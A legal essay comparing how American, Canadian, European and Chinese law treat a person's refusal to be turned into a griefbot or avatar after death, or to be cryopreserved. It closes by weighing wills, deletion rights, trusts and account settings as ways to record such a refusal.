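Suppose Ruth was a schoolteacher, never famous, who kept a signed note with her will: "Nobody may make a chatbot or avatar of me." After her death, her son decides to make one anyway. He could do it at home. The Chinese news site 中工网 reported in *AI“复活”逝者要有清晰边界* (2026) that a Peking University student took a little over three hours to rebuild his father, who had died five years earlier, as an AI agent. Or Ruth's son could pay a company to make one from her messages and recordings. Whether the note would stop him or the company depends partly on where Ruth lived.

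| | Does it stop her son at home? | Does it stop a company? | What she can control |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No | Rarely | Whether online services release her messages |
| Canada | No | Probably not | Very little |
| France | No | Only a company she instructed while alive | Whether services keep, erase or pass on her data |
| Italy | Probably not | Partly | Access to her accounts, and publication of her letters and portrait |
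| Spain | No | Partly | Access to her accounts, and who can sue over her image |
| Denmark (2025 proposal) | No | Only if the copy is public and her heirs object | Little beyond her choice of heirs |
| China | No | Probably not, if her family agrees | Her relatives' access to her data |

Some of these answers are predictions, because most of the rules are older than griefbots.

Her son can legally reconstruct her at home, for much the same reasons everywhere. Data protection laws usually exempt what people do for personal or household purposes, and laws about faces and voices mostly cover advertising, sale or publication. Allowing private use is fairly easy to defend, since enforcing a ban would mean searching mourners' computers. The law's treatment of companies is harder to defend, because regulators can inspect them.

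### The United States: her accounts

American law deals with Ruth's accounts separately from her face and voice. Nearly every state has adopted some version of the Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act (RUFADAA), a 2015 model law. It governs what executors and other representatives can obtain from companies such as Google.

The act ranks the instructions a person might have left. A choice she made in a company's own tool, such as Google's Inactive Account Manager, comes first. Her will or a similar document comes next, and the company's terms of service apply only if she left neither. If she gave no instruction, the act treats the contents of her messages as if she had refused to share them. Her executor can normally get a list of whom she wrote to and when, but needs a court order to read the messages.

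This is probably the most useful protection American law gives a private person, but it binds only the companies that hold her accounts. Her son can use the messages she sent him without anyone's permission, and her executor can read whatever is on her laptop.

The uniform text bars an executor from using the authority it grants "to impersonate the user". This clause is presumably meant to stop executors from sending emails in a dead person's name, but a court could also apply it to an executor who downloads an inbox to build a griefbot. It would not help against a relative who already has the messages.

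### The United States: her face and voice

Claims about privacy and reputation mostly end at death. *A Right to Be Left Dead* notes an exception in Rhode Island, where families can sue over a defamatory obituary published within three months of the death. The right of publicity, a legal right to control commercial use of one's name, face or voice, outlasts death in roughly half of US states. It continues for 20 years after death in Virginia, 40 in New York, 50 in Louisiana, 70 in California and 100 in Indiana.

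The law of the state where someone lived at death often decides whether anyone can control the use of their likeness afterwards. After Marilyn Monroe died in 1962, her executors said that she had lived in New York, which saved her estate California taxes. Half a century later, a federal appeals court held her estate to that statement. New York did not then recognise a right of publicity after death, so the company that claimed to own Monroe's could not enforce it.

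Whether Ruth qualifies for protection matters more than how long it lasts. California protects only people whose name, voice or likeness had commercial value when they died, or gained it because of their death. Washington State also protects ordinary people, but for 10 years instead of 75. The statutes mostly cover advertising and merchandise. A company that charges her son for a private avatar makes money from her likeness, but a court might not count a sale to one family as the kind of commercial use the legislators meant.

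New York and California have newer laws on digital replicas, which are realistic computer-generated copies of a person's voice or appearance, but neither law would protect an ordinary person such as a schoolteacher. New York's 2020 law gave people who regularly worked as actors, singers, dancers or musicians a property right in performances by their digital replicas. At first a producer could avoid liability with a clear notice that nobody had authorised the copy. In December 2025 the state tightened the law to require consent from heirs or executors for commercial uses. Since January 2025 California has required consent before anyone puts a replica of a dead "personality" in a film or sound recording, with exceptions for uses such as news, documentary and satire. Violators are liable for at least $10,000.

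Tennessee's ELVIS Act (2024) comes closer. It protects everyone's voice and likeness, and it covers companies whose tools exist mainly to copy particular people without authorisation. After a death, however, whoever inherited the right can give that authorisation, so if Ruth's son inherited hers, he can authorise the copy she refused.

Bartholomew criticises New York and Louisiana for applying the same tests to the living and the dead, because he worries about giving the dead too much protection. Treating the two alike also disadvantages someone like Ruth. A living woman can go to court to defend her refusal, but when she dies, the right to refuse passes to people who may want to consent.

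The NO FAKES Act would give everyone a national right over realistic digital copies of their face and voice. Its sponsors reintroduced it in Congress in April 2025, but it had not become law by the end of that year. The right would last for ten years after death, and heirs could renew it, up to a total of seventy years, if they showed that they were still using the person's voice or likeness in public. Tennessee's right can also lapse after ten years if nobody uses it commercially. These conditions suit singers whose records are still sold, but they work badly for a refusal, because a family that respected Ruth's wishes and kept her out of public view would lose the power to stop others from recreating her.

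Even the federal bill would not cover text-only griefbots, such as Joshua Barbeau's simulation of his fiancée, because it concerns only voices and visual likenesses.

### Canada

The lawyer who wrote in National Magazine about the widow with two small children found almost nothing in Canadian law that would stop her, whatever her husband had wanted. British Columbia, Saskatchewan, and Newfoundland and Labrador expressly end privacy claims at death. Elsewhere the statutes do not address the point, and the lawyer found no court that had allowed such a claim to survive the person's death.

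An older Canadian doctrine, "appropriation of personality", might reach further. It lets people sue when someone uses their identity for commercial gain. In 1995 a publisher brought out a book of photographs and conversations from a journalist's meetings with the pianist Glenn Gould, who had died in 1982. Gould's estate sued and lost. The trial judge suggested in passing that the right might pass to heirs, but the appeal court decided the case on copyright and left that question open. It held that Gould had owned no copyright in what he said in conversation, and that the journalist owned the copyright in the text he made from it. So a person who wants to control recordings of herself talking can't safely assume she owns the words in them.

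Copyright in the letters Ruth wrote would pass to her heirs, who could object if someone else copied them. But if the person building the griefbot is the heir, nobody else could use the copyright to object.

Prince Edward Island, New Brunswick, Saskatchewan and Yukon have laws that help executors collect a dead person's digital assets, such as accounts and photographs. Because these laws do not cover what anyone may then make from that material, they are more useful to a family that wants a griefbot than to a person who refused one.

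Canada's federal privacy law covers businesses and exempts what individuals do for "personal or domestic purposes". A bill introduced in June 2026 to replace it would keep that exemption in substance. The lawyer concludes that Canadian law has no instrument "to lock a likeness after death". That seems right about likeness, but it slightly understates the protection the present law gives to data. A business may disclose someone's information without consent once the person has been dead for twenty years, which implies that consent still matters before then. It is unclear who could give or withhold consent on the dead person's behalf, and a griefbot company would naturally ask the relative who was paying for the service.

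Quebec's civil code once required the heirs' consent to use a dead person's image. The legislature removed the reference to heirs in 2002, and the courts have not yet settled what protection remains.

### Europe

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers only living people. One of its recitals leaves member states free to make rules about the data of the dead, and those rules differ considerably. The GDPR still matters to griefbot companies, because Ruth's living sister could object if they used what she had written to Ruth, even where Ruth's own refusal had no legal force.

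Since 2016, France has allowed people to leave directives on whether companies should keep, erase or pass on their data after death. A person can name someone to carry out the directives, and a company cannot use its terms of service to remove this right. Without directives, the heirs can ask for the information they need to settle the estate. They can also close the accounts and object to further use of the data.

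The law provides for two kinds of directive. One covers all of a person's data. Ruth was meant to lodge it with a certified third party and record it in a national register, but years after the law passed, the government had still not issued the decree needed to create that register. The other goes to a particular company and covers the data it holds. Ruth could have sent one to a social network she used, but not to a griefbot start-up that opened after she died.

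By default, a 2018 Italian rule lets relatives and others exercise a dead person's data rights if they have an interest of their own, are acting on her behalf, or have "family reasons" that deserve protection. While alive, she can prevent this for online services by sending the company a written prohibition, which must be specific and freely given. She can withdraw the prohibition at any time, and it can't stop people from pursuing their financial rights after her death or defending themselves in court.

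A case from Milan shows what relatives can obtain without such a prohibition. A young chef died in a car crash in 2020 that also destroyed his phone. His parents wanted his photographs, videos and recipes, partly for a project in his memory, and in 2021 a court ordered Apple to help them get into his account. Few people would begrudge them this, but the same order would have supplied the material for a griefbot. Their son, who was in his twenties, could have prevented that only if he had thought to write to Apple before he died.

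Italy also has an older, stronger rule in its 1941 copyright act, which forbids publishing someone's private letters, or exhibiting or reproducing their portrait, without consent. After a death, close relatives give the consent, but the dead person's own written wishes prevail in every case, so a note like Ruth's would override her family's decision on these matters. Lawmakers in 1941 had printed letters and photographs in mind, so a judge would have to decide whether a program that composes new letters in her style "publishes" the old ones. An avatar made from her photographs seems to fit more easily under the ban on reproducing a portrait.

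Spain's 2018 data law is similar to Italy's. Relatives, partners and heirs may ask online services for access to a dead person's data, or for its correction or deletion, unless she expressly forbade this. Even then, heirs can obtain data about her property.

All three countries give real legal force to a person's refusal to let others access her data. But none of their data laws covers relatives who already have the data they need to build a griefbot, or gives a person a simple way to let her family read her messages but not build anything from them. Someone who wants only to prevent a griefbot may therefore have to deny her children access to her photographs as well.

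In 2025 Denmark's government proposed amending the copyright act to prohibit publishing a realistic digital imitation of another person's appearance or voice without consent. The protection would last for fifty years after death, with exceptions for satire and parody. It would cover private people as fully as celebrities, so it would protect a schoolteacher far more than California's rule does. But it applies only to imitations made available to the public, so it would not cover an avatar that talks only to Ruth's son. It would not cover a text-only chatbot either. After Ruth's death, her heirs would presumably be the ones to give consent.

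### China

China probably has the largest trade in avatars of the dead. AFP's *Checking risks from AI avatars* (2026) describes one customer, Zhang Xinyu, whose father died of cancer and who then commissioned an avatar that looks and sounds like him. Chinese law also gives families clearer remedies than American or Canadian law does.

Under the Civil Code, a dead person's spouse, children and parents can sue anyone who violates her name, likeness, reputation, privacy or remains. If none of them is alive, other close relatives can. In October 2026 the Beijing Internet Court publicised a case about a biotechnology company that had used a photograph of a dead man surnamed Yao to advertise goods in its online shop. His five children sued, and the court ordered the company to apologise on the shop's home page and compensate them for their distress and losses, as Zhang reports in *电商擅用已逝百岁老人肖像推销，五子女获商业使用侵权赔偿*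 (2026).

This works well when the family and the dead person want the same thing, but the code does not require the family to follow her wishes about her likeness. It does give her a veto over organ donation, since relatives can donate her organs only if she did not refuse while alive. Lawyers quoted in the Shanghai newspaper 文汇报's *“复活”逝者* (2024) warned that a company risks liability if it has neither authorisation the person gave while alive nor her family's consent. A company following that advice would consider itself safe with the family's consent, even if she had refused in writing.

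A refusal has more force over data. China's Personal Information Protection Law lets close relatives consult, copy, correct or delete a dead person's data for their own legitimate purposes, unless that person had arranged otherwise. The law exempts data handling for personal or family affairs, so Ruth's son would again be free to work at home with the data he has.

China also regulates companion chatbots directly, through measures on "human-like interaction services" that have been in force since 15 July 2026. The measures cover services offered to the public that imitate a person's character, ways of thinking and manner of speaking to provide continuing emotional interaction (Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, 2026). A commercial griefbot fits this description almost exactly, even if it communicates only in text. The Peking University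 student's home-made agent falls outside it because he was not offering it to the public.

Yet none of the measures' 32 articles mentions the dead, their heirs or a refusal. The full text (translated into Japanese by a law firm as *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*, 2026) protects the person who uses the service. Users can delete their chat history, and the company needs their separate consent before it trains a model on sensitive information from their conversations. If Ruth's son were the customer, he would hold these rights. The measures also require training data to come from lawful sources, which might help Ruth a little, but only if some other law made it unlawful to use her messages.

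Some of the rules would limit griefbots anyway. Companies may not provide virtual relatives to anyone under 18, so a Chinese company could not sell the widow in National Magazine a simulated father for her children. Companies must also make clear to users that they are talking to a machine, which would rule out Super Brain's deception of an elderly mother.

In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, proposed in an earlier draft to ban services that simulate an elderly user's relatives. The ban would have covered the imitation of the woman's son even if everyone had been honest with her. The final measures drop it and require only that companies guide elderly users and warn them of risks. The ban would have protected elderly users rather than the people simulated, so a younger widow could still have commissioned an avatar of a husband who had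 refused one.

The regulator issued a second set of rules, on "digital humans", as a draft on 3 April 2026. The draft covers virtual figures that simulate human appearance, so it excludes text-only chatbots. Companies would have to label such figures continuously, and anyone who used a person's sensitive information to build one would need that person's separate consent. The lawyer Huang Chunlin explains these duties in *数字虚拟人新规解读和对零售行业的主要影响及合规建议* and discusses what should happen when an actor withdraws consent. CTILS' *Analysis of China’s Draft Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services* (2026) gives the fines for breaches as 10,000 to 200,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $30,000) and, like Huang's article, does not mention the dead.

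If the consent rule covers the dead, nobody may build an avatar of someone who did not agree while alive, which would end much of the present trade. But under the Civil Code a person's legal capacity ends at death, so a court could equally decide that the rule protects only the living and that the family's consent is enough for the dead. The second reading seems more likely because it fits what companies already do. The draft was still not final on 5 August 2026, when the law professor Chen Bing, in *构建良性治理生态，促进数字虚拟人技术发展应用* (2026), urged the authorities to bring it into force soon.

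Some Chinese scholars do not think a refusal should settle the matter. Chen Xiyi, a legal researcher in Shanghai, argues in *“数字逝者”技术的媒介性与关系型规制* (2025) that the law should protect the bond between the living and the dead rather than the separate interests of either. Chen would set different rules for private mourning, mourning in a shared space and mourning that has become public, and would have those affected negotiate instead of relying on instructions the person left while alive. This is close to the view that survivors share the decision. Ruth would be the only party unable to take part in that negotiation, though her note would be evidence in it.

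### When the heir is the one who wants it

Most of these laws grew out of disputes over advertisements, films and inheritances, in which a relative went to court because someone was making money from a famous face or a company refused access to an account. Legislators gave relatives power because a lawsuit needs a living claimant and because families usually defend their dead. Families often do, as when Qiao Renliang's father asked for the removal of the synthetic videos of his son and Yao's children sued the shop.

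The arrangement fails when the relative is the customer. In 2018 Germany's highest civil court let the parents of a 15-year-old girl, who had died after being hit by an underground train, read her Facebook messages. They hoped to learn whether her death was suicide. The court held that her contract with Facebook had passed to her heirs, just as paper letters and diaries do. The case did not involve a griefbot, and the parents had a strong reason to look, but an heir with a worse reason would have inherited the same messages.

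A refusal is more likely to be enforced when the family is divided. If Ruth's son published an avatar of her in China, her daughter could try to sue him under the Civil Code, and the note would help to show that he had violated their mother's interests, not just offended his sister. If the daughter didn't sue, a court might never see the note.

Spain has had a partial remedy since 1982. Its law on honour, privacy and image lets a person name someone in her will to defend these after her death, and relatives can sue only if she named nobody or the person she chose has died. She could choose a friend who agreed with her refusal, or an organisation, which can sue for up to eighty years after her death. Someone other than the customer could then sue a company that used her face or voice commercially. The friend would still have to find out that an avatar existed, and the law contains much less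 about text-only chatbots.

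## What the law does with a refusal about one's remains

Suppose Ruth's son wants more than a chatbot and hopes to have her brain stored so that someone can revive her one day, but her note also says "Do not freeze me." The rules on data and likeness would not help her, because a dead body comes under law that judges and legislators made for burial, cremation and organ donation. Storage has to begin within hours of death, so whoever controls the body in those hours usually gets their way.

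### Who controls a body

In England, Ruth can decide who gets her house but not what happens to her body. In the leading case, from 1882, Henry Crookenden had asked a friend, Eliza Williams, to cremate him, but his family buried him. She had the body dug up and cremated abroad, then sued his executors for her costs. She lost because a dead body is not property, so nobody can leave it to someone in a will.

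The executor has the right to hold the body and the duty to dispose of it. Mullock and Romanis (2023) explain in *Cryopreservation and current legal problems* that if there is no will, both fall to the family, starting with a spouse and then the children. Neither the executor nor the family has to follow the dead person's instructions.

Judges take those instructions seriously when relatives go to court. In 2008 a judge let an uncle cremate his 15-year-old nephew, who had died in custody, because the boy had wanted cremation. His mother had wanted a burial. Mullock and Romanis conclude from cases like this that courts mainly try to follow the dead person's most settled wish, and they expect courts to do the same in a dispute over cryonics. That is encouraging for Ruth if someone brings a case. If her son is her executor and nobody else objects, no judge will see her note. Her best protection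 in England is to choose an executor who agrees with her.

French law requires burial or cremation, which protects people who refuse cryonics, though mostly by accident. Many US states let people appoint someone to control their remains, and some make written directions binding. Otherwise the next of kin generally decide.

### The case of JS

In 2016, a British court allowed the cryopreservation of a 14-year-old girl known as JS. She had a rare cancer and hoped that someone might cure and wake her, "even in hundreds of years' time". Her mother supported her. Her father, who had not seen her in person since 2008, at first opposed the plan. Nobody under 18 can make a will in England, so after her death both parents would have had an equal right to deal with her body.

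*Terminally ill teen won historic court ruling to preserve her body* (Tingle, 2016) called the case probably the first in the world to deal with cryonics. Law & Religion UK's *Cryonics and the law* disputes the word "historic", with good reason. The judge, Peter Jackson, was settling a quarrel between the parents. He gave the mother sole authority over the body and barred the father from interfering, but stressed that the court was "not approving or encouraging cryonics", as the Law Gazette reported. He also repeated that English law gives nobody a right to dictate how others treat their body after death.

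He could help JS because she was still alive, and her distress about what would happen was part of the welfare the court had a duty to protect. The same reasoning could help a dying girl who dreaded that a parent would have her frozen, but not someone whose wish came to light only after her death.

The judge also suggested that cryonics might need proper regulation, after the hospital complained that the volunteers who prepared JS's body were disorganised and under-equipped. Cryonics currently falls outside the Human Tissue Act 2004, which governs the use of organs and tissue. Under that act, a person's refusal to donate organs for transplant or research prevents their family from agreeing to donation. A person in England has no such power to stop their family from having them frozen.

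### A refusal that binds relatives

American cryonics organisations have usually relied on the law of anatomical gifts, which lets people leave organs to a hospital or their whole body to a medical school. Alcor, one of the largest, stores members only if they have arranged to donate their remains to it, according to its *General Terms and Conditions for Cryopreservation Membership*.

California's health department obstructed this arrangement by withholding death certificates and permits from cryonics organisations until a judge stopped it in 1990, as Reason's *Chilling Effect* recounts. A month earlier, another California judge had declined to protect Alcor from prosecution if it froze a mathematician with a brain tumour before the tumour killed him. A cryonics organisation can receive someone only after legal death, when the person can no longer object.

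The Uniform Anatomical Gift Act, a model law last revised in 2006, lets people refuse in advance to have their bodies donated. The Organ Donation Alliance counts 47 states that have enacted the 2006 version. Maine Legislature's *An Act To Adopt the Revised Uniform Anatomical Gift Act* (2007) prints the text with the drafters' comments. Anyone may sign a refusal, which bars everyone else from donating the signer's body or any part of it unless the signer revokes or expressly limits the refusal. The drafters suggest a one-sentence form containing the words "refuse to make any anatomical gift of my body or any part".

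This is close to what Ruth needs. She can put the refusal in her will, and it holds even if a court later finds the will invalid. If she were dying and could not write, she could tell two adults, as long as at least one of them was neither a close relative nor anyone else with an interest in the matter. An organisation that knows of her refusal is not allowed to accept her body.

If a woman refused to donate her body or organs, her son can't authorise the donation after her death, but in Tennessee an heir can authorise a copy of her voice or face.

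So legislators can write a binding refusal when they want to, and in this case they did it although organ refusals can cost lives. The provision still has several weaknesses as a defence against cryonics:

- **Someone has to know about it.** The ban on accepting a body applies only to people who actually know of the refusal. When the drafters wrote their comments, they knew of no donor registry that recorded refusals. Rescuers and hospitals must make a reasonable search for one, but nobody can sue them for failing to.
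- **It covers gifts, and there may be other routes into storage.** The act leaves ordinary disposal of the body to other laws. In the early 2000s Michigan regulators decided to treat another large organisation, the Cryonics Institute, as a cemetery. A son with authority over the funeral might argue that he was choosing a resting place and giving nothing away. It is unclear whether a court would accept this.
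- **A child's refusal is weaker.** If a minor dies before 18, either parent can revoke it.

People can also undo a refusal without meaning to. If Ruth signs one and years later ticks "organ donor" on her driving licence, the later choice replaces the refusal as far as her organs are concerned. The licence permits only transplants and treatment, but the act lets relatives add other purposes, such as research, unless the donor has ruled them out. Because the brain is an organ, these rules, read literally, might allow her son to give hers to a cryonics organisation. She could prevent this by writing that she gives her organs "only" for transplantation.

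People who leave their bodies to science face a similar problem. *Can You Be Cryogenically Frozen After Death Against Your Wishes?*, by Khoury, notes that such a body could in theory go to a cryonics facility, but considers this extremely unlikely because other researchers need bodies so badly. Brain emulation may eventually make this kind of use more plausible, since a laboratory that scanned donated brains to emulate them would presumably call its work research.

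### When relatives ignore the paper

There seems to be no reported case of anyone using a refusal under the uniform act to keep a body out of cryonic storage. The closest cases are mostly about people who wanted to be stored, and they show how well a signed document holds up when the family objects.

Courts can uphold a person's decision about their remains even when relatives object. Orville Richardson of Iowa signed up with the cryonics organisation Alcor in 2004 and died in 2009. His brother and sister, who opposed the plan, buried him without telling Alcor. Alcor sued, and in 2010 the Iowa Court of Appeals held that the siblings had no power to override his gift of his body and had to cooperate in digging him up. If relatives can't cancel a gift even after burial, they should not be able to make one that the dead person had refused.

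Danielle Baker was 31 when she died unexpectedly in Kentucky. She had signed a contract with Oregon Cryonics and a document giving it her remains. Istvan, in *We need better laws to protect the rights of future frozen cryonicists*, describes how a volunteer drove through the night to show the papers to the coroner. But her family had her cremated three days later. "It doesn't really matter what the decedent wanted," the head of Oregon Cryonics said afterwards.

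That claim is too sweeping, given what the Iowa court decided. Istvan, who supports cryonics, thinks the officials broke no Kentucky law, and notes that such gifts may fail when the recipient isn't an accredited hospital or research centre. The uniform act also allows gifts to an "other appropriate person" for research or education, so a court might have disagreed, but nothing would have been left to preserve by the time it could rule.

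If Ruth's son ignored her refusal, she would be in a slightly better position than someone cremated against their wishes, which nobody can reverse, because a court can order someone to take a body out of storage and bury it.

When the baseball player Ted Williams died in July 2002, his family fought over whether he should be cremated or cryopreserved. His 1996 will asked for cremation and for his ashes to be scattered off the coast of Florida. His son, John Henry, had him stored at Alcor instead, with the agreement of his younger daughter, Claudia. They then produced a handwritten note from 2000, apparently signed by all three of them, saying they wanted to go into "bio-stasis" after death. The executor accepted the note as Williams's later wish, but his elder daughter, Barbara, did not, and several of his friends also said he had wanted cremation. Mullock and Romanis report that Barbara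 asked a court to have him thawed and returned, but dropped the case after the siblings settled a separate dispute about money, and he stayed at Alcor.

No judge ever decided what Williams had wanted. His children either followed his changed wishes, if the note was genuine, or overrode a clear instruction. Either way, his will was weaker than a refusal under the uniform act would have been, because a request for cremation does not plainly forbid a gift of the body. Medical schools routinely cremate the bodies people leave them. Someone who does not want cryonic storage should therefore refuse it explicitly.

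### Changing one's mind at the end

Mary Robbins of Colorado had signed up with Alcor in 2006. When she died of cancer in February 2010, her family said she had changed her mind in her last days. Alcor disputed this and, after a court fight, took custody of her remains. Either Alcor stored her against her final wish, or her family nearly deprived her of the chance of revival she had arranged.

Under the uniform act, a dying donor can revoke a gift by telling two adults, at least one of whom must be disinterested, so not a spouse, parent, child, grandchild or sibling. If she tells only her daughters, the revocation does not count. The rule protects donors from relatives who invent a change of heart, but it can also exclude a real one, because dying people often talk mainly to their families.

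Even a nurse's testimony that an Alcor member had changed her mind might not be enough. A gift made in a will can't be revoked aloud, and Alcor's members make theirs in a document that they declare to be a last will for their remains. If a court accepted that description, a dying member would have to put her change of mind in writing. If she couldn't sign it, someone else could sign for her, but only at her direction and in front of two witnesses.

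She would also need to refuse to make a gift, not just revoke the one she had made. Under the act, revocation alone leaves relatives free to donate the body themselves. A woman who told her nurse "I've changed my mind about Alcor" would have cancelled her own gift without stopping her son from making a new one.

Alcor's paperwork makes a late change even harder. Members promise not to sign anything that contradicts their arrangements. Alcor's *Authorization of Anatomical Donation* also lets it spend the money they set aside for their preservation on defending its claim to their remains. If a daughter went to court to report her mother's last wish, Alcor could therefore use her mother's money to oppose her. Under Alcor's *Cryopreservation Membership Agreement Addendum*, if an heir makes preservation impossible, Alcor keeps any remaining preservation money instead of returning it to the estate.

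Alcor uses these terms to guard against relatives who falsely claim that the person changed their mind. Storage costs tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars, and relatives who stand to inherit that sum have a motive to lie. But the terms equally block relatives who are telling the truth.

### What members can say about being revived

This law covers how a body gets into storage, but almost none of it covers whether anyone may revive the person later, because nobody can yet do so. Any rules on revival will be in the agreements between cryonics organisations and their members.

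Alcor members record their decisions on a form called the addendum. They choose between storing the whole body and storing only the head, and say what should happen to the rest. They decide whether Alcor should go ahead after a bad accident or only if some brain tissue survives, whether it may publish their names, and who gets any leftover money. The form has no place to say when they would like to be revived, by what method, or under what conditions they would rather not be, so a member who would accept a repaired body but not an emulation cannot record that preference on it.

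The form's closest option to a refusal is to go ahead only if brain tissue remains. A member who chooses it declines storage that could not bring her back, but she can't use the form to decline a revival that would leave her with severe brain damage.

A member could write her own conditions and send them in, but under the general terms they count only if an Alcor officer accepts them in writing, and storing her does not amount to acceptance. Alcor promises to make good-faith efforts to follow the choices on the form, but it keeps "sole and absolute discretion" over whether it does. It can also amend the agreement by giving the member thirty days' written notice, which a member already in storage cannot read. And it may have to transfer stored members to another organisation with different policies.

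Even the choices on the form can fail to be carried out. Laurence Pilgeram, who died in 2015 at 90, had contracted for Alcor to store his whole body. Mullock and Romanis report that its technicians took only his head. The rest of his body was cremated, and his son received the ashes by post. The son sued, and according to court records Alcor gave him several different explanations.

Leaving revival open can fairly be defended, because nobody knows what the options will be, and a condition written today might keep someone in storage for centuries over a danger that had long disappeared. Alcor acknowledges in its terms that future laws may decide whether revival is allowed. But the forum commenter who wanted a guaranteed right to die would have to negotiate for it.

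### If a refusal turns up later

Suppose Ruth's son tells Alcor that she left no instructions and donates her body, which Alcor stores. Twenty years later, a friend finds her signed refusal in a box of letters. In a state with the uniform act, the son's gift was never valid, because her refusal barred him from making it. Alcor did nothing wrong in accepting her, since it didn't know about the refusal. The act gives little guidance on what should happen next. When a gift fails, custody goes to the person with the duty to dispose of the body, who in this case is her son.

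If he has died, the duty may pass to grandchildren who barely remember Ruth, or there may be nobody who can be found to take it on. The friend could write to Alcor, which might well prefer burying Ruth to a public dispute. If Alcor declined, the friend might have no right to bring a case.

She could face a further obstacle in England. A body is not normally property, but Mullock and Romanis argue that it might become property once a company has used its skill to preserve it. The friend would then be asking the company to give up something it owned.

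While Ruth remains legally dead, the law on refusing medical treatment does not protect her either, because it covers only living patients. If revival became possible and legislators began to treat stored bodies as patients, her note might count as an advance refusal of treatment, provided it met the legal requirements. In England, a refusal of life-saving treatment must be signed and witnessed, and must state that it applies even if life is at risk. "Do not freeze me" would fail because it lacks that statement, and it also does not address whether to revive her once she has been frozen.

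## How a refusal could be recorded so that it lasts

Ruth's signed refusal was genuine and clear, but while it lay in a box of letters, Alcor could not act on it.

A lasting record has to meet five conditions. Other people must be able to tell that Ruth really made it, and what it covers. Anyone about to reconstruct or store her must see it before they act, and must be required to obey it. It must also still work decades or even centuries later, because her recordings or her brain could outlast everyone who knew her. No existing or proposed record meets all five.

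| | Proves who made it | What it can cover | Found in time? | Whom it binds | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clause in a will | Yes | Anything | Rarely | Mainly the executor | The paper lasts, the executor doesn't |
| Right to deletion (proposed) | If someone checks the request | Data only | Unnecessary once the data are gone | Companies holding the data | For good, except for copies |
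| Trust | Yes | Rights she owned | Often, by commercial users | Trustees and commercial users | Until its term ends |
| Account setting | Yes, by login | One account | Yes | One company | Until the company changes its terms |
| Public register (proposed) | If it checks identity | Standard choices | If companies must look | Companies, if a law backs it | While someone pays for it |
| Machine-readable notice | Only who controls a website | That website | By software that looks | Usually nobody | Until the web address lapses |
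| Likeness matching | Yes, with identity papers | Face or voice | After publication | One platform | While someone reviews the matches |

### A clause in a will

Harbinja and two colleagues would let people put a "do not bot me" clause in a will or a platform's settings, and make it binding unless the evidence showed a public interest in overriding it. One of the colleagues, Marisa McVey, has also suggested adding it to other contracts, according to the Law Society of Scotland's *Academics propose anti-"ghostbot" clauses for wills* (2023).

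A will is good evidence of who made a refusal, because witnesses watch the person sign it. It also lasts. In England, anyone can order a copy once the will has gone through probate, and the archive goes back to 1858. But families often don't read a will until after the funeral, and by then a relative may already have uploaded videos to an app, as the widow in National Magazine did at three in the morning. A griefbot company in another country would also have no reason to order a copy.

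Even someone who has read the clause may be free to ignore it, since a will mostly directs the executor. In *How to draft a will to avoid becoming an AI ghost* (Belanger, 2025), a report for Ars Technica, the American estate planner Katie Sheehan suggests forbidding the executor to give the person's texts, voice, image or writings to any AI tool. She would put the same ban in a power of attorney to cover the time before death. These bans would stop an executor from handing over Ruth's laptop, but they would not cover the messages already on her son's phone.

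Ruth could strengthen the clause by leaving her son money on condition that he never makes an avatar of her, with the money going to his sister if he does. Courts often enforce such conditions if they are clear. The sister would have a reason to check that he complies, but the arrangement would be unpleasant for a grieving family.

Lawyers have little experience with clauses that refuse digital revival. *Something strange in the neighbourhood*, an article by the English solicitor Jamieson, describes a "sudden demand" for them after publicity about ghostbots. But Sheehan, who reviews estate plans every day, said in 2025 that she had never seen one and that no client had asked for one. ElderLawAnswers' *AI and Digital Afterlife* (2026) still calls the law on AI resurrection "unsettled at best".

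### Deleting the material

Victoria Haneman, an American law professor, would give the dead control over their data but not over what other people make. In *The Law of Digital Resurrection* (2025), she proposes a right to have the source material deleted. Belanger reports that she would ideally allow twelve months for this, so that the family can grieve and open the estate first.

One of Haneman's reasons is fairness. More than 60 per cent of Americans die without a will, and poorer people, women and members of racial minorities are less likely to have a valid one. She also thinks a right to stop private reconstructions directly would be needlessly complicated and would put the interests of the dead above those of the living. In her view, existing law can probably deal with commercial reconstructions.

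Deleting a person's data is a very good way to make their refusal last, because nobody then has to find, interpret or obey it.

But deletion also removes letters Ruth's children might have treasured, and twelve months gives her son plenty of time to build the griefbot first. Sheehan points out that Ruth would have to delete the data herself or authorise her executor to do it, unless a statute or a court gave that authority. People without wills would therefore depend on a statute that let their relatives ask for deletion, and those relatives may be the ones who want the griefbot.

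A writer on the security blog flyingpenguin objects that Haneman treats data as though it "behaves like physical matter". Physical records can also be hard to get rid of. In 1860, in a field behind his house, Charles Dickens burned the letters people had sent him. Other people had the letters he had written, and more than 14,000 of those are now in print. In *What the Dickens*, Schafer, Briggs and colleagues use the bonfire to argue that law alone won't earn people's trust, and that people need tools to help them decide what to delete while they are alive.

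The novelist Terry Pratchett had more success. After his death, a steamroller crushed the hard disk that held his unfinished work, as he had wanted. This was easy because the drafts were on one disk and a loyal assistant looked after it. Ruth's messages in a family group chat would be harder to erase because they are on every relative's phone, and probably in their backups.

### Robin Williams's trust

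Under a trust, the owner of a right transfers it to trustees, who must follow written terms. When one trustee dies or retires, another takes over, so the arrangement can outlast any of them. Robin Williams's 25-year restriction on the use of his image works this way. An advertiser who wants to use his face in 2030 will need permission from trustees, and the terms forbid them to give it.

When the restriction ends in August 2039, the charity he created will make the decision. *A Right to Be Left Dead* reports that experts doubt the arrangement will necessarily prevent exploitation, because the charity has fiduciary obligations. Its directors must use its assets to serve its purposes, and they could find it hard to justify leaving a valuable right unused.

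Recording a refusal for a fixed term would follow the older custom of sealing private papers. *Data of the Dead* notes that many public figures seal theirs for a set number of years after death. Others require someone to destroy them. Sealing often protects people who are still alive, so it makes sense for it to end once those people have died. A fixed term suits a wish to delay revival much better than a wish never to be revived.

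Ruth owns the copyright in her letters, though in most places she has no right of publicity worth putting in a trust. In Britain, the European Union and the United States, the copyright generally lasts for seventy years after her death. If she left it to a friend or a trust instead of her son, someone other than the customer could object when a company copied the letters. Copyright is one of the few tools an ordinary person already has, but it might fail here because courts have not settled whether feeding letters to a chatbot infringes it.

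### Settings on accounts

Google lets people arrange for their data to be deleted automatically after they die. Facebook lets users choose to have their account deleted or appoint a "legacy contact" to look after their profile. The login is decent evidence of who made the choice, and the company that has to carry out the instruction already has it.

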